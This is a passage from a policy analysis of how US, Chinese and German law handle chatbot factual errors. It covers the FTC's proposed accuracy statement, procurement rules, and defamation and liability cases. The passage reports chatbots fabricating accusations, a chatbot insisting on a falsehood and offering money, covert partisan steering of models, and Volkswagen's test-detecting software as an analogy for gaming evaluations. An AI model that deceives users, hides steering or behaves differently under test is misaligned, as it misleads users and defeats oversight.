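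Regulating only products would leave each deployer to discover the underlying model's weak subjects for itself, which is also a drawback of the EU's approach. But rules for products can be combined with rules for models. Providers could report results with search on and off, and deployers could test their own products where mistakes are dangerous. The largest providers also sell finished products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so a rule for products would cover them anyway.

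### What the White House audits cover

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its most advanced models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and report to an independent committee of its board. The risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

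Factual errors are not on that list. An auditor might examine whether a model deceives people, since researchers often treat honesty as part of alignment, but a model that merely gets a date wrong would pass. The auditor also has to judge whether a company's controls work, which doesn't require producing an error rate that buyers could compare.

The companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor, but there is no deadline for the audit itself, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary, though the accord says it may make sense to turn them into law "over time", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer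 Reports, had urged the Senate to make independent audits compulsory. They too were concerned with catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Microsoft's absence matters for reliability because the company provides Copilot, one of the assistants that the EBU audited. The accord also leaves out Perplexity, the Chinese providers and every small company. The six signatories made commitments only for their most advanced models, so a cheaper model that answers far more of the public's questions might never be audited.

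## US federal demands for truthful AI

The White House accord's audits leave out factual errors, but the Trump administration has demanded truthful AI in two other ways. The federal government requires truthfulness in its contracts for language models, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed treating some untruthful AI as a deception of consumers. Neither measure sets an error rate, and the FTC's proposal excuses ordinary hallucinations. But the replies to the proposal help show which reliability rules American free-speech law might allow.

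### What agencies must ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

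Taken literally, a duty to be truthful would rule out every model on the market, as China's first draft would have done. The instructions to agencies are milder. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, memorandum M-26-04 from the White House budget office, told them to request at least four things from a vendor:

1. A policy on acceptable uses of the model.
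2. A "card" that summarises the model, the system around it or its data.
3. Tutorials or guides for users.
4. A way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

A card often includes test scores, but the memorandum does not name a test or set a pass mark. A vendor whose model gets a third of factual questions wrong could supply all four items and still win the contract. An agency may also ask what the developer did in training to improve factual accuracy, how the model is instructed to handle conflicting information, and how the model scored on tests of accuracy or honesty. It may ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any other government, which seems to include American states.

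Agencies should write these requirements into the contract as conditions of eligibility and payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified, the agency can terminate the contract for default. A vendor would not lose its contract over one wrong date, but it might if it ignored complaints about wrong dates.

Purchasing rules avoid one difficulty that European regulators face, because a buyer usually knows what it wants the model for. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. An agency could test competing tools on old incident reports and choose the one with the fewest errors. The memorandum doesn't require this, however, and if the agency buys through a reseller, the original developer may not share its results.

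The rules do not apply to national security systems, and agencies can use free open-source models without following them, though they should still check those models first. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish vendors' documents or users' complaints, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly agencies have applied the rules since then. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

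### The FTC's reasoning

The second demand began with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how federal law on deception affects state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI output. The FTC then drafted its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and its members voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft (Federal Trade Commission, 2026). The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 31 July.

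Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a company deceives people if it does or omits something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter important to their decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), from a marketing news site, explain how the FTC applies this test to AI:

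1. AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, the best output that their technology and resources allow. The FTC cites slogans such as Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Users rely on that promise. The FTC cites a Forbes column's figure that over 90% of them don't fact-check AI answers.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other aim may therefore deceive them. The FTC's example is a model trained to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices" when someone asks a factual question.
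4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the aim, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.
5. Obeying a state law is no excuse. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, federal law overrides it, which lawyers call preemption.

The FTC accepts that users want more than accuracy. IAPP's *A View from DC* quotes it as writing that they may also expect a chatbot to be brief, clear and relevant, and that some will ask for deliberately inaccurate output as entertainment. The FTC objects to aims that users neither asked for nor would expect.

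### Hallucinations don't count

Arnold & Porter notes that, in the FTC's view, hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology do not by themselves violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, but a company may be liable if it misrepresents how often they happen.

Suppose one chatbot gets 30% of medical questions wrong because it is badly made. Another gets 2% wrong, but its developer has secretly trained it to favour one party's account of history. The proposal targets the second company, although the first company's chatbot probably does more harm. The first company faces little risk under the proposal if it makes no claim about accuracy beyond a vague slogan.

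The line between a technical limit and a design choice is also less clear than the FTC assumes. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by another law firm, points out that developers decide how readily a model guesses and how readily it admits uncertainty. Google sharply cut Gemini's hallucination rate between versions, which also suggests that developers have some control over it. If a company leaves a model prone to guessing because customers like getting an answer, then by the FTC's own logic it has sacrificed accuracy to popularity without disclosing that aim.

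If the FTC followed this argument, its proposal could reach many ordinary hallucinations. It would then have to show that the company chose to let the model guess rather than merely failed to prevent it, which would probably require internal documents or testimony. Cases about political steering have the same problem. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment re*, a submission from the libertarian Cato Institute, ask how the FTC would distinguish a mistake from a political agenda, and whether companies could escape by calling every distortion a hallucination. An examiner who only counts wrong answers would not have to establish why the model gave them.

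### Did anyone promise the best possible answer?

The first two steps of the FTC's argument are weaker than they look. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), who ran the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and wrote in a personal capacity, supports the FTC's general aim. But he argues that much of the language the FTC quotes, such as "like an expert in your pocket", is "puffery", the legal term for boasts that ordinary people don't take seriously.

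When a promise is only implied and its meaning is unclear, the FTC's own policy calls for evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey, but the FTC offers none. Sayyed adds that the 90% figure shows at most that people rely on chatbots, which they could do while expecting the company to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law.

The evidence that companies secretly distort facts is also thin. According to Sayyed, the FTC relies mainly on a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He suggests that an agency that makes advertisers prove their claims should meet a similar standard.

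Another of his objections is less convincing. The FTC normally looks closely before acting against a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, since competition should discourage sellers from deceiving customers. Sayyed thinks many chatbots may fit this description, though he grants that some answers are harder to evaluate than others. Chatbots are cheap and heavily used, but users often can't judge their answers.

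The third step assumes that there is a "best" output and that steering produces a worse one. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody could show that either list was more accurate. Sayyed would therefore confine the FTC's theory to things the agency can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to.

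The FTC could still act against real deception under a narrower theory. If a company advertised that it did not train its model to favour any political view, but its training instructions were written to make the model favour one, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the instructions without having to decide whether any single answer was true.

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's AI Act is the FTC's main example of a state law that might force companies to deceive people. PPC Land reports that xAI sued over the original version in April 2026 and the US Justice Department joined the suit. The state then replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the FTC thinks the new law "poses many of the same concerns". A developer that could be liable for a customer's discriminatory decisions might quietly adjust its model's output to make group outcomes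 more equal.

The law covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It has little to do with chatbots that get facts wrong. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), submitted by those two digital-rights groups and a third, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the law's main requirements as documentation from developers and notices to the people affected.

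Correcting bias can improve accuracy. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which worked well for white men and badly for many other people until developers improved the training data. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026), an advocacy group's submission, cites an algorithm for allocating medical funding that treated lower spending by Black patients early in an illness as a sign that they needed less care. Fixing that error would make the algorithm fairer and more accurate. In other cases, making outcomes equal might reduce accuracy, and a company that accepted this loss without telling its customers might mislead them.

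Even then, the law would not force the company to deceive anyone. Sayyed points out that the company could follow Colorado's rules and tell its customers that it does. The FTC itself accepts that a good enough disclosure prevents deception, so a company can obey both governments.

A policy statement also lacks the force of law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare the proposal to the Federal Communications Commission's 2005 policy statement on internet access. That agency later tried to enforce its principles against Comcast, a cable company, but an appeals court threw out the order because no statute gave the agency the necessary authority. The FTC can sue under a statute against deception, but it would still have to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicted with that statute.

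A state law requiring companies to publish accurate error rates would survive even under the FTC's theory, since it would give customers more true information. A state law requiring companies to alter their models' answers would be more vulnerable to challenge.

Some critics of the proposal share the FTC's dislike of state rules. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI measures nationwide, most of them in the states. It argues that companies can't build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state can set the rules for everyone. That is a good argument for one national standard on reliability, if there is to be a standard at all. But the institute wants Congress to write the national framework and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

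### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech, including much false speech. There is an exception for fraud, which is why the FTC can punish a false advertisement, but there is none for falsehood in general.

Critics argue that the proposal crosses this line because developers express themselves through the models they build. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show and how to show them as protected expression. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that choosing a model's training data, goals and instructions is a similar kind of editing. They add that users have their own right to receive what the model writes. Sayyed is more cautious. The Court has not ruled on generative AI, and Justice Amy Coney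 Barrett raised it as an open question in that case.

Inserra and colleagues compare chatbots to newspapers. The *New York Times* promises "all the news that's fit to print", and Fox News used to call itself "Fair & Balanced". Many people think neither slogan is true, but few would want a federal agency to decide whether they are. The comparison works well for a question about immigration policy, where users want different things from an answer, but less well for one about a drug dose, where almost everyone wants the same thing.

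The FTC's examples make its position harder to defend, because they concern left-wing aims, such as "equity", and courts are especially hostile to rules that punish one side of an argument. The proposal exempts limits that a company imposes for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech that the Constitution doesn't protect, but Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from what she wanted. The exemptions may be sensible, but they don't follow from the law on deception.

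Enforcement could also be one-sided. The three digital-rights groups list occasions when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions or lavishly praised Elon Musk. They see these as examples of the steering the FTC says it opposes, yet the FTC took no action against xAI. Meanwhile, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Trump called the company "radical left". Jindia and colleagues also harshly criticize Grok, but they don't want the FTC to use its new theory against xAI either, because the constitutional problem would be the same.

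The FTC would also have to decide whose facts to use. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now describes that statement as "not an evidence-based claim". A chatbot that followed either source could look accurate to one administration and inaccurate to the next. Evans and colleagues feared this kind of political capture in their own proposal.

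According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would likely reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strong when a company has made a specific false claim about its product, but weak when the FTC must decide that a chatbot's account of history is worse than another before it can find deception.

### Would it also stop a duty to publish test results?

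In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Requiring a company to announce that its model puts ideology before accuracy would probably fail that test, because it would force the company to adopt the government's opinion of its work. Requiring it to report that the model answered 79% of 3,000 listed questions correctly would be much closer to the kind of disclosure *Zauderer* allows.

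The critics disagree about which disclosures a law could require. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a well-designed law could require model cards and perhaps system prompts, the standing instructions developers give their models. They are open to mandatory test scores later but doubt that current tests are good enough, because reviews have found that many don't measure what they are meant to and that irrelevant factors can affect the results. Jindia and colleagues argue that *Zauderer* does not cover broad disclosures by online platforms, since these resemble a demand that a newspaper explain its editorial policy. Yet they also recommend transparency and regular audits of AI tools, without explaining how the government could require either.

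Their comparison with editorial policy seems stretched for a raw test score, because a provider can publish how many questions its model got right without explaining or defending any editorial choice. The worry about flawed tests is more serious, but it applies mainly to what people infer from a score. People can dispute whether AA-Omniscience measures reliability in general and still agree on how many answers matched the key. A law could require only that number and the name of the test, and let companies add their own explanation.

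The answer key would have to be uncontroversial too. If officials wrote a test that marked "vaccines do not cause autism" as wrong, every provider would have to publish a score based on treating a political position as fact. A question about the heating value of coal coke carries no such risk. Limiting an American test to questions with clear answers may therefore be legally necessary as well as good practice.

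Other types of rule would face more difficulty:

- A minimum score would keep a model off the market because of what it writes. The three digital-rights groups regard any federal accuracy standard as a restriction based on content, which courts rarely uphold. A limit for a narrow product, such as a dose calculator, would probably have a better chance than one for every chatbot.
- A duty to test models and keep records does not dictate any answer. But the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, which would make providers draw on diverse sources, comes closer to telling a company whose views to include.
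- A purchasing rule is the safest. The same groups concede that Executive Order 14319 may well be lawful for models that the government buys for itself.

The objection is strong against a duty to repeat what officials believe, and fairly strong against a general pass mark. It is much weaker against a duty to publish results, though courts have not settled how far *Zauderer* extends and could decide otherwise.

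### A request to label sources

In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the FTC to go further. It worries that China, Russia and Iran fill the web with free material that chatbots then learn from or cite. Its research found that American models drew disproportionately on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts. It wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by an adversarial government.

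FDD argues that such a label would not require anyone to decide what is true. It would help a reader who didn't know that an account of the war in Ukraine came from Russian state media. But it could only supplement a measure of accuracy, not replace one, because it shows where a claim came from rather than whether it is right. An official Chinese source may be the best one for the text of a Chinese regulation, while an error from an American website would carry no warning. Choosing which countries to list as adversaries would also be a political decision.

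### Requiring evidence for advertised accuracy

Many of the FTC's critics would accept a simpler, existing rule called substantiation, which requires a company to have evidence for any factual claim it makes about its product. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports the FTC's allegation that independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general content. The FTC told the company to stop advertising accuracy figures without enough evidence. Texas took a similar approach in its settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries to hospitals.

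When a company advertises a figure for its model, the FTC only has to compare it with a measured one. ZwillGen would have the agency rely on the principle that companies must support their advertised claims, in place of its new theory. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation like this principle because it covers only claims that companies chose to make, so the government would not be compelling new speech. They think test scores could already serve as support, even if the tests aren't ready to become compulsory. FDD would count records of a model's main data sources as part of the evidence.

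The principle does not help with a company that makes no measurable claim. Inserra and colleagues note that no trial could confirm a promise to be helpful or truth-seeking, unlike a claim that a product prevents disease. They would leave such promises to public education about AI. Strict enforcement could even make advertising less informative, because the safest response for a company is to remove specific figures from its ads and keep the vague slogans.

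A true number can also mislead. A customer who saw an advertisement citing Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.7% hallucination rate for summaries might assume the rate also applied to questions the model answers from memory. The FTC could treat that as an implied claim, but it might need a survey to prove that people understood the advertisement that way.

Three imaginary chatbots show what each approach would pick up:

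| | 30% of answers wrong, sold as "helpful" | 2% wrong, secretly partisan, sold as "truth-seeking" | 10% wrong, sold as "99% accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's proposed theory of steering | Not a target | A target | Not a target |
| Evidence for advertised accuracy | No measurable claim to check | No measurable claim to check | Exposes the false claim |
| Published scores on a common test | Shows the errors | Shows few errors and may miss the bias | Shows the errors |

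Only the common test would reveal the first chatbot's errors, but it might well miss the second chatbot's bias. The test would also make advertising claims easier to check, since a company that published a 10% error rate could hardly advertise a rate of 1%.

The FTC could learn more about error rates without waiting for Congress. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to supply information, and PPC Land reports that it used this power in September 2025 to ask seven chatbot companies about child safety. Sayyed suggests using it again to find out what AI companies promise, what their customers expect and whether secret steering happens. In the same order, the FTC could ask how often the companies' models are wrong and how they measured it. To turn the answers into a binding rule for the whole industry, the FTC would have to go through a formal process with hearings and court review,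 and show that the rule was within its powers.

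## Lawsuits over false statements by chatbots

The main alternative to setting standards in advance is to let people sue after a false answer has harmed them. Nobody then has to choose a test or a pass mark for the whole industry, because a court looks at one statement and its effects. But in most such cases the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and there is no agreed standard of reasonable care for chatbots.

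### A radio host accused of embezzlement

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it called the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host, and the real lawsuit made no accusations against him. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the story was false.

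Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial, for three separate reasons:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl admitted that he knew the story was false.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false.
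3. Walters conceded that he had suffered no loss. He had also never asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can win punitive damages.

The warnings helped OpenAI because they gave readers a reason not to believe the text and were evidence that the company had taken care. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that there is little point in bringing a claim if disclaimers are enough to defeat it. AEI sees a benefit in the ruling because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

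The ruling may be narrower than that. Riehl was close to the ideal reader for OpenAI because he had the real complaint, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and checked. An employer who asked about a job applicant would see the same general warning and might hire someone else without checking. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that the court's first reason will become harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots more.

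### The student and the imaginary campus

A Chinese court reached a similar result in a case that began on 29 June 2025, when a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. It described a campus that doesn't exist. When he objected, it said it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. He then pasted in information from the university's website. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), a legal newspaper, reports that the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan.

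The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, or in January 2026, according to Gowling WLG. Neither side appealed. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court reasoned that a chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant Liang had to prove fault. It found that the company was not at fault because it had warned users and taken steps to reduce hallucinations, and that Liang had not shown any actual harm.

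The ruling is a first sign that a court will accept roughly what other companies already do, plus a warning, as "effective measures" under China's rules. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges also feared that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would hold back innovation.

In February 2024, by contrast, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The two results are consistent because an airline's customer can reasonably expect its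 website to be right about its fares, while few people would expect a general chatbot to have authority to hand out 100,000 yuan.

### Two German rulings against companies

German courts have been harder on companies. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written overview. It began with "yes" and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview had apparently confused the shop with unrelated firms, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publisher.

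In *LG München I, Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about a publisher and a related company in its AI overview, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users know they must check AI answers. The court replied that the overview was Google's own statement because it contained claims found on none of the linked pages. It added that Google could have compared the text with those pages, and that the feature would be of little use if users had to check every overview.

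The court also worried about leaving victims with nobody to sue. The publishers couldn't sue the websites, because the websites had never made the claims. European data protection law didn't help them either, since it protects people, not companies.

The order is a preliminary injunction, and Google could still appeal it when DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) appeared in June. The judges thought a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but they left the question open because the publishers had complained and Google had not checked. If later courts adopt that limit, the first people to read a false accusation will have no protection.

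The second German case concerned a deployer, a beauty clinic whose chatbot had said that its two directors, known in the media as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic surgery, which they are not. The clinic said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm still ruled against the clinic, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation. The court reasoned that patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the clinic should have tested the question before launch. The clinic had easily fixed the problem afterward with an extra instruction and a word filter. It may take the case to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS.

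| Case | Defendant | Did the claimant have to show fault? | Did users' knowledge of AI errors help the company? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, 2025 | Provider | Yes | Yes | Claim dismissed |
| Hangzhou, 2025–26 | Provider | Yes | Yes, through its warnings | Claim dismissed |
| Hamm, 2026 | Deployer | No | No | Order to stop, plus €260 in costs |
| Munich, 2026 | Search company using its own AI | No | No | Order to stop |

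The rulings differed partly because Walters and Liang wanted money, while the German claimants mainly wanted the statements to stop. German courts can order that even against a careful company. The courts also disagreed about how much users trust chatbots. The Hamm judges saw no evidence that consumers distrust them and thought many trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

German law is not settled. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, the court took a markedly different view of the search company's role.

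### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Texas challenged a company's claim about its error rate rather than a particular error. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records, and at least four Texas hospitals used it. In its marketing, Pieces put its rate of "severe" hallucinations below one in 100,000, as Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The state's attorney general considered this figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it misled hospitals, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024).

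The figure means little without definitions. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries, 20 times the rate of one per 100,000 summaries. The company also has to decide which errors are severe. A wrong drug dose surely counts, but a wrong admission date might not.

Checking such a low rate would also take a lot of work. Even if an auditor found no severe errors, she would need to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 100,000.

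The September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly how it defines such figures when it advertises them. Pieces paid no money. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states don't need new legislation to regulate AI, which is true for false advertising. But Texas law did not require Pieces or its rivals to measure anything. Two companies could also define their figures clearly but so differently that a hospital couldn't compare them. For instance, one might count only errors that could injure a patient, while the other counted every wrong fact.

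### What is reasonable care?

Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Cason is right about the law, but the reply leaves open how much care is enough.

In both Walters and the Hangzhou case, the courts answered this largely by looking at the rest of the industry. Goldman objects that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its own standard, which smaller companies may struggle to meet. This approach also makes letting models guess look reasonable if every company does it. A US federal appeals court faced a similar problem in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when it held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though most tugs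 didn't carry them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A court could instead ask whether a particular design choice would have prevented the error. An outside brief in Walters' case suggested this approach, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. In Hamm the design choice was a word filter, and in Munich it was a comparison with the sources. For Walters, one possibility is a model that keeps declining to summarise a document it can't open. But a claimant will rarely know enough about a model's design to prove that such a change would have worked. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would ease this burden by borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product law, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed.

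A common standard could give courts a way to judge whether a provider had been careful. Suppose every provider had to ask its model about the same 1,000 real people and report how often the model invented a crime. If OpenAI's model did so for 30 of them and its main rivals' models for five, Walters would have had the evidence he lacked. If OpenAI's model had the lowest figure, the company would have had a better defence than its hired expert's opinion. A process standard would help too, since a company that skipped a required test would find it hard to argue that it had been careful.

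But providers could also use the same standard to defend themselves in court. Suppose a provider passes the test and then receives ten complaints that its model keeps calling one particular man a murderer. An average over 1,000 people doesn't show whether the model is accurate about him, yet the provider would cite its score. The EU's presumption of conformity already gives companies similar protection. To limit this, a law could treat test results as evidence of whether the provider took care, but not as conclusive proof. It could also remove the protection once someone has reported a specific error.

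### New Jersey's two bills

Strict liability avoids the question of reasonable care. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), another bill, contains similar wording. A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offences involving children. Both New Jersey bills were still in committee on 17 November 2026, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*:

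| | A5607 | A5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | October 2026 | May 2026 |
| Penalty per violation | $5,000, for breaking specified requirements | $20,000 |
| Does reasonable care excuse the company? | Not when a user is injured | Yes, if it made reasonable efforts |
| Status | Passed one committee 5–1–1, now before Appropriations | In committee |

The best argument for strict liability is that providers would pay for errors in proportion to the harm they cause. A provider would owe damages for telling a nurse the wrong dose but not for giving a quiz player a wrong answer, so no regulator would have to decide how much confidence a model needs before answering each of them. Providers would have a reason to spend most on preventing the most harmful errors, but also a reason to make their models refuse risky questions altogether.

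A5607 might do little for the people in these cases. Its duty covers injuries to users, but Walters and the Munich publishers were not users. Liang was a user but had no injury to show. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) addresses false answers more directly. It would impose liability for misleading or incorrect chatbot information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm.

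Neither New Jersey bill would fine a company for each ordinary false answer. At $5,000 per answer, fines for the four million monthly false answers in the earlier example would total $20 billion a month.

### Harms that courts cannot reach

A chatbot might wrongly tell 200,000 airline passengers that they can't claim €40 each. Together they would lose €8 million, but almost nobody would hire a lawyer over €40. They could sue as a group, but they would first have to find one another and show that they had received the same answer. Tedone notes that chatbots' answers vary between users and that often only one person sees them, which also makes it hard to prove in England that a statement seriously harmed someone's reputation.

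Many victims never learn what happened. A job applicant, for example, rarely finds out that a recruiter asked a chatbot about him.

Other errors, such as a slightly wrong account of a war that a model gives to a million pupils, have no victim who could sue. Scholars who want a duty against careless speech worry about these errors, and data protection complaints such as noyb's can't address them either.

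Lawsuits by consumer associations can allow courts to address more false statements by chatbots. In the Hamm case, an association sued a clinic, and no patient had to prove that the clinic's chatbot had misled her. The association won because the clinic had misled consumers about its own services, but the same law would probably not cover a general chatbot's mistake about history.

A common test for all providers would count the error about the war whether or not anyone had lost money. But no test is likely to include a question about one Munich publisher's online shop, so its owners would still need to go to court.

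## Comparison with emissions tests, food labels, credit reports and drug monitoring

Regulators already combine tests, published figures, complaints and lawsuits for many other products. Cars, food, credit reports and medicines make useful comparisons because their rules have run for decades and researchers have measured some of the failures. Credit reports are the closest match, since the law on them concerns whether statements are true. In the United States, the four systems work roughly as follows:

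| | Car emissions | Food labels | Credit reports | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Pollution per mile | Nutrients per serving | Truth of entries about a person | Benefits and harms to patients |
| Who tests before sale | Mostly the carmaker | The food company | Nobody | The drug company |
| Who finds later errors | Regulators and researchers | Regulators, rivals and consumer groups | The person concerned | Doctors and patients |
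| Error allowed | A fixed limit | A fixed margin | No set figure | No set figure |

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Carmakers must certify that their cars meet US emissions limits, and every car sold needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator. In the laboratory, a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds, which makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise.

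Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with such software, known in US law as a "defeat device".

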